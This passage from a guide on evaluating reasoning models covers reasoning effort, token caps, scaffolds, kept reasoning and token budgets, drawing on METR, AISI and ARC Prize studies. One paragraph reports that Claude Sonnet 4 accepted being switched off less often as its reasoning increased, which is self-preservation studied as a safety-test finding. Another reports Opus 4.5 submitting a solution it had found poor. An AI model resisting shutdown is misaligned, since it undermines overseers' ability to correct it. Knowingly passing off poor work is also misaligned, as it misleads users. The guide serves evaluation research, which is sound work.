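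The simplest task was counting. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have, with up to five distractors in between, such as statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with almost no reasoning, but when it reasoned more, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on prompts with mathematical distractors and to about 80% on prompts with code. With five mathematical distractors in the natural condition, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers but only 30% of its longest. The answers of OpenAI's o3 were mostly unaffected by the mathematical distractors, and in the controlled condition its accuracy on prompts with code rose with more reasoning.

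o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. When o3 recognised the puzzle, it tended to attempt the famous solution. Adding distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise and improved o3's accuracy.

In a third task, the model had to predict each student's grade in a real dataset of 500 students, using facts such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 example students and their grades to the prompt largely fixed this, another case in which examples helped by supplying facts.

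On 200 logic puzzles that required tracking many clues, the longest answers in the natural condition were less accurate than the shortest. Results in the controlled condition were much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the requested amount of reasoning increased.

Every question in the natural condition had both short and long answers, so harder questions alone don't explain the long ones. But a model may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake and is stuck, in which case the error caused the extra length. The controlled condition is better evidence that extra reasoning causes errors. The clearest losses in that condition were Claude Opus 4's on the counting task.

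Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and more reasoning did no harm on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. But real prompts often contain irrelevant material, especially when users paste in whole documents. Reasoning gave no detectable protection against it in Akimitsu's test either.

Reasoning effort can also change what a model says about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. They chose this test from a set of 15 because it had the clearest pattern. Most of the others had flat or irregular results, so the finding may not generalise. It still shows that a safety test at one effort level can miss behaviour that appears at another.

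The companies warn of similar problems in their 2026 models but give no figures. OpenAI says higher effort on GPT-5.5 can cause overthinking, unnecessary searches or worse output when instructions conflict, the stopping point is unclear, or the model has open-ended access to tools. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 can overthink simpler tasks at max effort.

### Choosing the effort and the cap

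It makes sense to choose the cap before the effort, since a cap that is too low distorts any comparison of effort levels.

1. Estimate how many tokens the longest correct answer needs, as Lawsen did for the Tower of Hanoi, and check that every item has a solution. If an answer won't fit, shorten the task or ask for the answer in another form.
2. Run a few dozen items at the highest effort you plan to test, with a generous cap. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max. The user pays only for tokens the model generates. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, a call that used all 25,000 would cost a dollar.
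3. Count the replies that reached the cap separately from the wrong answers. If there are any, raise the cap and run the whole set again, so that every result comes from the same conditions.
4. Run the same items at each effort level, setting the level explicitly. Record the accuracy, the number of tokens and the cost.
5. Repeat the comparison when the model changes, even if the names of the levels stay the same.

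Suppose a company runs 200 of its own questions through GPT-6.2 Astra at five levels and gets these results:

| Effort | Correct answers | Average output tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 140 (70%) | 1,000 | $0.04 |
| medium | 156 (78%) | 2,500 | $0.10 |
| high | 162 (81%) | 6,000 | $0.24 |
| xhigh | 164 (82%) | 15,000 | $0.60 |
| max | 162 (81%) | 40,000 | $1.60 |

Going from low to medium costs $12 more for the whole set and produces 16 more correct answers, at 75 cents each. Going from medium to high costs another $28 and produces six more correct answers, at $4.67 each. The two extra answers at xhigh cost $36 each, and with only 200 questions they could easily be luck. The company should choose medium if an error costs $2 to fix, and high if an error costs $10.

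An evaluator measuring the most a model can do has less reason to save tokens, and Anthropic recommends max effort for this purpose. But the results of Gema and colleagues are a reason to test lower levels too. If accuracy falls at higher effort and no replies have reached the token cap, the evaluator should read some of the items that changed from right to wrong. They may contain distracting material or conflicting instructions, and removing those could help more than any effort setting. When the model uses tools over many calls, the evaluator also needs a token budget for the whole run, because the cap applies only to a single call.

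## Choosing the scaffold and keeping reasoning between turns

Repairing software, searching the web or playing a game may take hundreds of calls to a model. The program that makes these calls is the scaffold, also called a harness. It gives the model tools, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and determines what goes into the next call.

The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. On one benchmark in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. But METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, found no clear difference between its plain scaffolds and the elaborate ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers. How much the scaffold matters seems to depend largely on what the model can still see of its earlier work.

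### How a scaffold calls a model

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. Whatever it needs to know about a task in progress has to be in the input, so the scaffold sends the history again each time. In ReAct, the simplest common design, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or the run reaches its token budget.

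Say someone asks a reasoning model to find out why a billing program sometimes charges customers twice. On the first call, the model finds that the double charges all fall on the last day of a month. It reasons that the fault is probably in the code for dates, not payments, and requests the file that handles dates. The scaffold opens the file and calls the model again.

If the scaffold saved only the visible part of the first reply, the model now has the complaint, its request for a file and the file's contents, but not its earlier point about the last day of the month. It may work that out again, which uses more reasoning tokens, or it may form a different theory and start reading the payment code. In a run of fifty calls, this can happen many times.

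Scaffolds written for chat models didn't have this problem, because the model's reasoning was part of its visible reply and so went into the conversation history automatically.

### How interfaces return and replay reasoning

OpenAI doesn't show developers the raw reasoning, so a scaffold can't copy it into the next call. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, explains two ways to keep the reasoning between calls. By default, OpenAI stores the reasoning on its servers and gives each response an ID. If the scaffold includes the previous response's ID in the next call, the model gets its earlier reasoning back. Organisations that don't allow OpenAI to store their data can instead request an encrypted copy of the reasoning and send it back with the next call. OpenAI's *Websocket events*, a reference page for its API,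 still lists the encrypted option for multi-turn conversations.

MiniMax, which released the weights of its M2 model in October 2025, returns the reasoning as readable text. Developers still have to send it back, and MiniMax (2025) found that many didn't. It attributed this mainly to OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, which is widely used but has no way to pass reasoning back. Many applications built on Anthropic's interface also left the reasoning out, although that interface supports it. An evaluator can therefore discard a model's reasoning unintentionally.

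The amount of reasoning worth keeping has also changed. A turn runs from the user's message to the model's final reply and can include many tool calls. With o3 and o4-mini, scaffolds needed to pass reasoning back to the model within a turn, but the API discarded it when the user wrote again because OpenAI had trained the models to do without it. With GPT-5.6, passing the previous response ID also keeps the reasoning across turns.

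Keeping the reasoning makes the input longer, so it doesn't always save money. For example, a model might make 30 calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, generating 3,000 reasoning tokens per call if it starts afresh each time and 1,000 if it can see its earlier reasoning. Starting afresh costs $3.60 in reasoning tokens. Keeping the reasoning reduces that to $1.20, but the scaffold then resends the first call's reasoning 29 times, the second call's 28 times, and so on. That adds 435,000 input tokens, which cost $3.48 at the full price, for a total of $4.68.

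Caching can reverse the result, because providers often charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent call. For o4-mini, the discount was 75%. At that discount, the repeated reasoning in the example would cost $0.87 and the total would be $2.07. OpenAI reported that moving from the older interface to the Responses API raised cache use from 40% to 80% in its tests.

### Measured gains from keeping the reasoning

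OpenAI reported an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software, from returning the reasoning with the same prompt and set-up. MiniMax published scores for M2 on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning dropped | Earlier reasoning kept | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
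| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| Tau² | 64 | 87 | 23 |

Both companies found only a small gain on fixing software bugs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so MiniMax's 2.2 points amount to 11 problems, which could be chance. The gains are much larger on BrowseComp, where the model searches the web for obscure facts, and on Tau², where it serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. This is probably because edited files and test results are still there on the next call, whereas a decision to rule out three websites may exist only in the reasoning.

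MiniMax, the model's developer, reported these figures itself and gives no margins of error. They also come from a model trained to alternate between reasoning and tool use. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* tells users that M2's "context is its memory" and that they must keep the full history, including the thinking. A model trained to rely less on its earlier reasoning might lose less performance when that reasoning is removed.

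### When the history no longer fits

A long run eventually fills the context window, even if the scaffold drops the reasoning. One fix is rolling truncation, where the scaffold deletes the oldest messages as new ones arrive. This is easy to program, but the model loses the earliest information. An agent that worked out the rules of a game in its first twenty moves may no longer have them in its context at move 300. The window also stays nearly full for the rest of the run, which can slightly impair performance.

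When a conversation reaches a set length, context compaction replaces the earlier history with a summary, which frees space in the context window. The next call starts from that summary. Details are still lost, but the rules of the game have a good chance of being kept.

In a sample result from OpenAI's compaction service, the user's original request for a dog-petting café landing page stays in plain text, and an encrypted item replaces the rest of the conversation. Evaluators can't read that item, so if an agent stops following an instruction after compaction, they can see the mistake but can't check whether the item left the instruction out.

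### METR's evaluations of o1-preview and o1

A scaffold can hold a model back in ways other than memory, as METR found when it tested the first reasoning models. In 2024, METR had access to o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini for about ten days before their release. It found that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but added that it could not "confidently upper-bound" what they could do.

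The disappointing score may not show the limit of what the models can do. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially in a few days, and a few more weeks of work might have produced another large gain. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, and the models' reasoning and planning seemed strong to METR's staff. Failing with one scaffold also doesn't rule out success with another, and a single successful run is enough to prove that a model can do a task.

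In public discussion of METR's o1 work, about 70% of failures were described as spurious, meaning that they had a fixable cause such as a misused tool. A METR researcher cautioned that this definition was broad. In his experience with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of these failures.

METR later tested an early checkpoint of o1, a version saved before OpenAI finished the model it released. With METR's baseline agent, the checkpoint did poorly. It did much better with a scaffold in which the model advises itself, proposes actions and rates them. METR's name for this design is Triframe, and METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes the steps in one version of it:

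1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that the options vary.
3. It gives each of the six commands two scores between −2 and 2.
4. The scaffold averages each pair of scores and runs the command with the highest average.

A command with scores of 2 and 0 averages 1, so it ranks below one with scores of 1 and 2, which averages 1.5. The procedure protects against occasional bad commands. If a quarter of a model's commands were useless, a simple loop would waste a quarter of its steps, while six independent proposals would all be useless only about once in 4,000 steps. The real benefit is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and may not recognise a bad command when it rates one. Triframe also uses far more tokens per action.

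The DeepSeek-V3 report used 76 tasks from the o1-preview evaluation and seven longer AI research tasks. Most of them involved cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering or the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running. METR hired experts to attempt the tasks, which took them five minutes to eight hours. For 12 tasks that needed expertise its testers lacked, METR estimated the time in other ways.

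METR uses the human times to express a model's performance as a task length. It marks each run as a success or failure and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human needs. METR defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. DeepSeek-V3's time horizon was about 30 minutes, shorter than o1's. A 50% chance of success is a lenient standard, and when METR required 80%, none of the models it compared could manage tasks longer than 20 minutes.

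DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model, but it was as sensitive to its scaffold as the o1 models. It didn't perform well with METR's simple scaffold, which worked well for most leading models, but it improved significantly with Triframe. METR observed that the model sometimes repeated the same failing action many times and seemed to have little training as an agent. An elaborate scaffold can partly make up for that lack of training, so it may help less with later models that have had much more agent training.

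### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The largest recent effect of a scaffold comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Scores reflect how efficiently the model plays compared with humans, so 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

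OpenAI became suspicious of ARC-AGI-3 when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed much longer commercial games, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to ARC Prize's official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

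OpenAI kept the reasoning between turns and replaced truncation with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. Without a score for each change on its own, we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it sells the interface it recommends evaluators use.

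ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
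| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward notes it writes. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. By default, ARC Prize doesn't give models extra tools such as code execution, so the difference comes from how the two harnesses manage the model's context.

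The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At max effort, the gain is 35.9 points. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

How much extra reasoning effort helped depended on the harness. Raising effort from low to max increased the score by 45 points in the Standard harness, but by less than one point with the adapter. This is probably because a model needs a lot of reasoning on each move if it has to work out the game again every time, and can use less if it keeps its earlier conclusions. The adapter scores were also so close to 100% that there was little left to gain. Someone who tested effort only with the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed the highest setting.

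The results with effort set to "none" are harder to explain. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with "none" as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so some of this could be luck. If "none" meant that Astra produced no reasoning, the adapter had no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it raised the score by 61.5 points. Compaction, or a fuller record of the game, would then have to account for most of the gain. ARC Prize doesn't separate these effects either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra at "none" in the adapter beat Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

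ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness provides all the information needed to solve the games and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Standard score therefore measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar game when it has to manage its own memory through notes, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well it learns with the memory features its developer built.

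Identical conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something they normally rely on. A model with more practice at writing notes could rank higher without being better at working out games. The human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had just been thinking, so the adapter is closer to their situation in that respect. With the adapter, Astra at max effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

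The 99.9% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a developer. Developers can keep the reasoning and use compaction through OpenAI's ordinary API, so the Standard result has an elicitation gap of at least 37 points relative to what they can get. But ranking Astra against another company's model requires the same kind of harness for both. According to The Next Web, many reports, including its own launch coverage, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

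### Plain scaffolds against vendors' coding agents

If scaffolds matter this much, a company's own coding agent should get more out of its models than a generic loop does. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR researcher Jurkovic tested this by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

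Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a main loop but can start more copies of the model to search the code or plan the next steps. Both come with far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each developer has tuned its scaffold for its own models. METR had developed Triframe for o1-preview and hadn't optimised either of its scaffolds for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

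METR used bootstrapping to draw many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result favors METR's scaffold. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from vendors' agents.

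The transcripts suggest why Codex and Claude Code didn't do better. People usually supervise these products as they work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 with Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more, as if someone might reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it repeatedly used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the answers.

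METR checked several other explanations. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens, and its score with Claude Code was still rising near the limit. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. METR also fixed scoring code that had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, which might have done better. Jurkovic doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, and he thought better instructions against giving up early could help both agents moderately.

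So the experiment rules out a huge advantage for the vendors' agents on these tasks, but not a moderate one. METR also compared them with the better of its own scaffolds for each model, which in preliminary measurements was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. If METR had used one scaffold for both models, a vendor's agent might have come out ahead.

### When the scaffold does part of the task

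Custom scaffolds can still produce very large gains, especially for weaker models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong "builder" models write scaffolds for weaker "target" models without further training. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each builder had 195 sample questions with answers. It could write prompts, code or checks, try them on the target, study the mistakes and revise its scaffold before the final test.

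The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, and every combination of builder and coding agent produced some gain. Gemini-3.5-flash improved less, partly because it started with a higher score and had less room to improve.

Qian and colleagues attribute most of the gain to code that took over unreliable reasoning, separate procedures for each type of question, and strict control of the answer's format, rather than to getting GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer or try more answers. One of the four tests includes questions such as where one character thinks another believes an object is. A short program can answer these by recording who was in the room each time the object moved. On BigToM, another of the four, the best scaffolds found rules that could produce the answers.

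The 91% score therefore measures GPT-5.4-mini and the builder's program together. A company that plans to deploy both needs to know this combined score, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.4-mini had a hidden ability to track beliefs. The same caution applies to a more advanced set-up in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built map readers, planners and a maze solver for individual games, and ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But because Astra wrote the tools itself, they are better evidence of its ability than a program supplied by another model would be.

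Qian and colleagues also ran the builders in different coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. The choice of agent made a modest difference compared with the choice of builder model, which fits METR's result.

These studies suggest that a bad scaffold can lower a strong model's score far more than an elaborate one can raise it. Discarding Astra's memory cut its score by more than a third, whereas an agent tuned by the model's developer brought no measurable gain over METR's general designs. The exceptions are models with little training in using tools, like DeepSeek-V3, and tasks that ordinary code can partly solve.

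### Picking a scaffold for a test

A plain loop is a reasonable starting point for a current model if it keeps the reasoning and uses compaction as the developer intended. Evaluators should check that the reasoning reaches later calls, because a missing field often produces no error message. They can look at the input to the third or fourth call, or compare reasoning tokens per call with retention on and off. When OpenAI turned retention on for ARC-AGI-3, Sol spent less time reasoning before each action.

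The next step is to try at least one scaffold with a different design on a few dozen tasks. These tasks should be separate from the final test, because otherwise the scaffold may be fitted to the test questions. METR used a separate set of development tasks when it tested DeepSeek-V3. If the alternative scaffold performs much better, as Triframe did for o1, the first scaffold was limiting the model's performance and more work on scaffolds is needed.

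People who use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Codex have less to decide, because OpenAI already keeps reasoning and compacts long conversations there. A developer whose application still calls a reasoning model through Chat Completions has more to gain from keeping reasoning between turns, particularly if the application makes many tool calls for each request.

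## Choosing the token budget and the number of attempts

A token budget limits a trajectory, which is one complete run of a model on a task, including all its calls and submissions. An agent that needs two million tokens to repair a program will fail with a budget of one million, even if it makes no mistakes. Evaluators also decide how many times the model may try and how to combine several answers into one score.

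In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the token budget and the number of attempts affect scores on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget above its usual level added about 12 points on two benchmarks and almost nothing on some others. Extra attempts helped wherever the team tested them, but a user who can't tell which answer is right would get only part of that gain.

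### Six models under two kinds of feedback

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It used 86 command-line tasks (TerminalBench), 100 software problems (SWE-Bench Pro), 12 expert-level mathematics problems (FrontierMath), 100 difficult medical conversations (HealthBench) and 100 expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam).

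Every model ran in the same plain ReAct loop at high effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The scaffold compacted the history once the history passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and each submission triggered a prompt to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The run ended if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

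In the no-feedback condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Oracle feedback showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and these runs ended at the first fully correct submission. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, for about 24,000 runs in total.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests. Those results all came from runs with oracle feedback and covered a partly different set of models. One test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system or a file to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

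### Reading a success curve

A cumulative success curve shows the share of runs that submitted a correct answer within any given number of tokens. Suppose four of ten runs succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens. The curve is at 20% at one million tokens, 30% at five million and 40% at ten million. One set of long runs therefore also gives an estimate of the success rate for every smaller budget.

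If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent and "cap" is the whole token budget. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, a rise from 57% to 60% over the last doubling gives a slope of 3/0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. This is the slope at the end of the curve, and the next tenfold increase may not add ten points.

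The team treats a slope below 1 as a plateau. That threshold is strict for tests of this size, because one or two late successes can change the label from "plateau" to "still rising". One model has 500 runs on Humanity's Last Exam in each condition, and two successes in the second half of the budget give it a slope of 1.3. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5.

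The curve also can't fall, because a run keeps its credit after the first correct submission. Gema and colleagues found that extra tokens can hurt performance, which such a curve would not show. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports 1,193 cases where a model was right with a small budget and wrong with a larger one, even though it finished its reply both times. Model rankings in that study changed with the budget.

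### Where a larger budget helped

The table gives the six models' average gain when the budget rises from the usual published level to the one McFadyen and colleagues used. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest one. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
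|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores appear insensitive to the token budget only because the two budgets compared are so close. Scores were still rising for all six models at ten million tokens. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is also high. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and this is how many tokens the runs had used after 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks normally stop much sooner. Between one million and ten million tokens, scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more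 capability*.

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems, has a wide error margin (11.7 ± 11.0 points), and may be affected by newer models having seen some of the public problems in training. The comparison with usual practice is also not quite fair. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, sets a hard limit of one million tokens but makes the model submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. McFadyen and colleagues' curve counts a run as a failure if it hasn't submitted an answer by one million tokens, but Epoch AI's rules would have forced that run to answer, and the answer might have been right.

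HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with every model levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when the model can use them to search, revise or check its work. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, but a model in a medical conversation gets no feedback that its advice was incomplete. The scaffold or the grader could also have caused the plateau, so the result doesn't prove that more computation can't improve medical answers.

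### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for a success.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose from the oldest model to the newest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, most on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter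 as many output tokens.

Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, but they can also solve tasks that older models can't, and those tend to be long. A small token budget can therefore understate their improvement. Suppose an older model scores 30% at one million tokens and 33% at ten million, while a newer one scores 40% and 60%. The improvement is 10 points at one million tokens and 27 at ten million. Newer models gained much more from extra tokens than older ones did on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or no more on the other three benchmarks.

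According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), early reasoning models such as o1 probably improved with more tokens only up to about the largest amount they had used on a task in training. Some recent models keep improving well past that amount, at least in some fields. Outsiders can't check this directly, because developers don't publish how much computation each training task used.

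### AISI's results on cyberattacks

AISI had already found the effect in cybersecurity. It worked on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, a company that also tests models on cyberattacks. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Both found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

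The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so if one gain takes 5 million extra tokens, the next gain of that size will take 10 million and the one after that 20 million. Even with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running each of the 71 tasks five times would therefore cost roughly $3,550 per model.

*More compute, more capability* converted these results into time horizons. AISI required a success rate of 80%, rather than METR's usual 50%. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

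The 14-hour figure is rough because when a model solves almost every task, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. In May, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's warning that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon reliably.

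AISI compared the human time for 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one, and found that tokens rose roughly in proportion to time, or somewhat more slowly. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which is a much steeper rise than it found in its own data. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so a week-long task should need at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the rule of thumb gives a million times as many. It is therefore not useful for planning, although the general finding that longer tasks need more tokens is.

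Other studies of security agents have had mixed results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with the budget, but that spending more money and more tool use made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive work. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), larger simulated budgets barely improved one model's results on Cybench. But the simulation was based on finished runs, so it couldn't show what would happen beyond their limit, and the model had hit that limit in about 81% of its failures. In METR's own check, quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is better evidence that performance on software tasks can level off.

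### Submitting more than once

McFadyen and colleagues compared how often a run's first submission was correct with how often any of its submissions was correct. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, they counted a score above the median of 0.38 as a success.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
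| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Without feedback, most runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, except on TerminalBench, where about a third used up the budget.

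Some of the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from elimination. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but other questions can also have few plausible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, 13 different random guesses have a 65% chance of including it, whereas an exam would allow only one guess.

The gains without feedback look more realistic, but they also depend on information the model didn't have. A run received credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and a model submits 12, then 18, then 12 again. The run counts as a success, but a user who read the final answer would see 12.

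McFadyen and colleagues rescored these runs by the first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct solution once they had it. This must refer to the last submission, since the first ones scored 12.7 points lower. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. An ordinary user can therefore get the no-feedback gains on SWE-Bench Pro, but not a good part of those on HealthBench.

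### One long run or ten short ones

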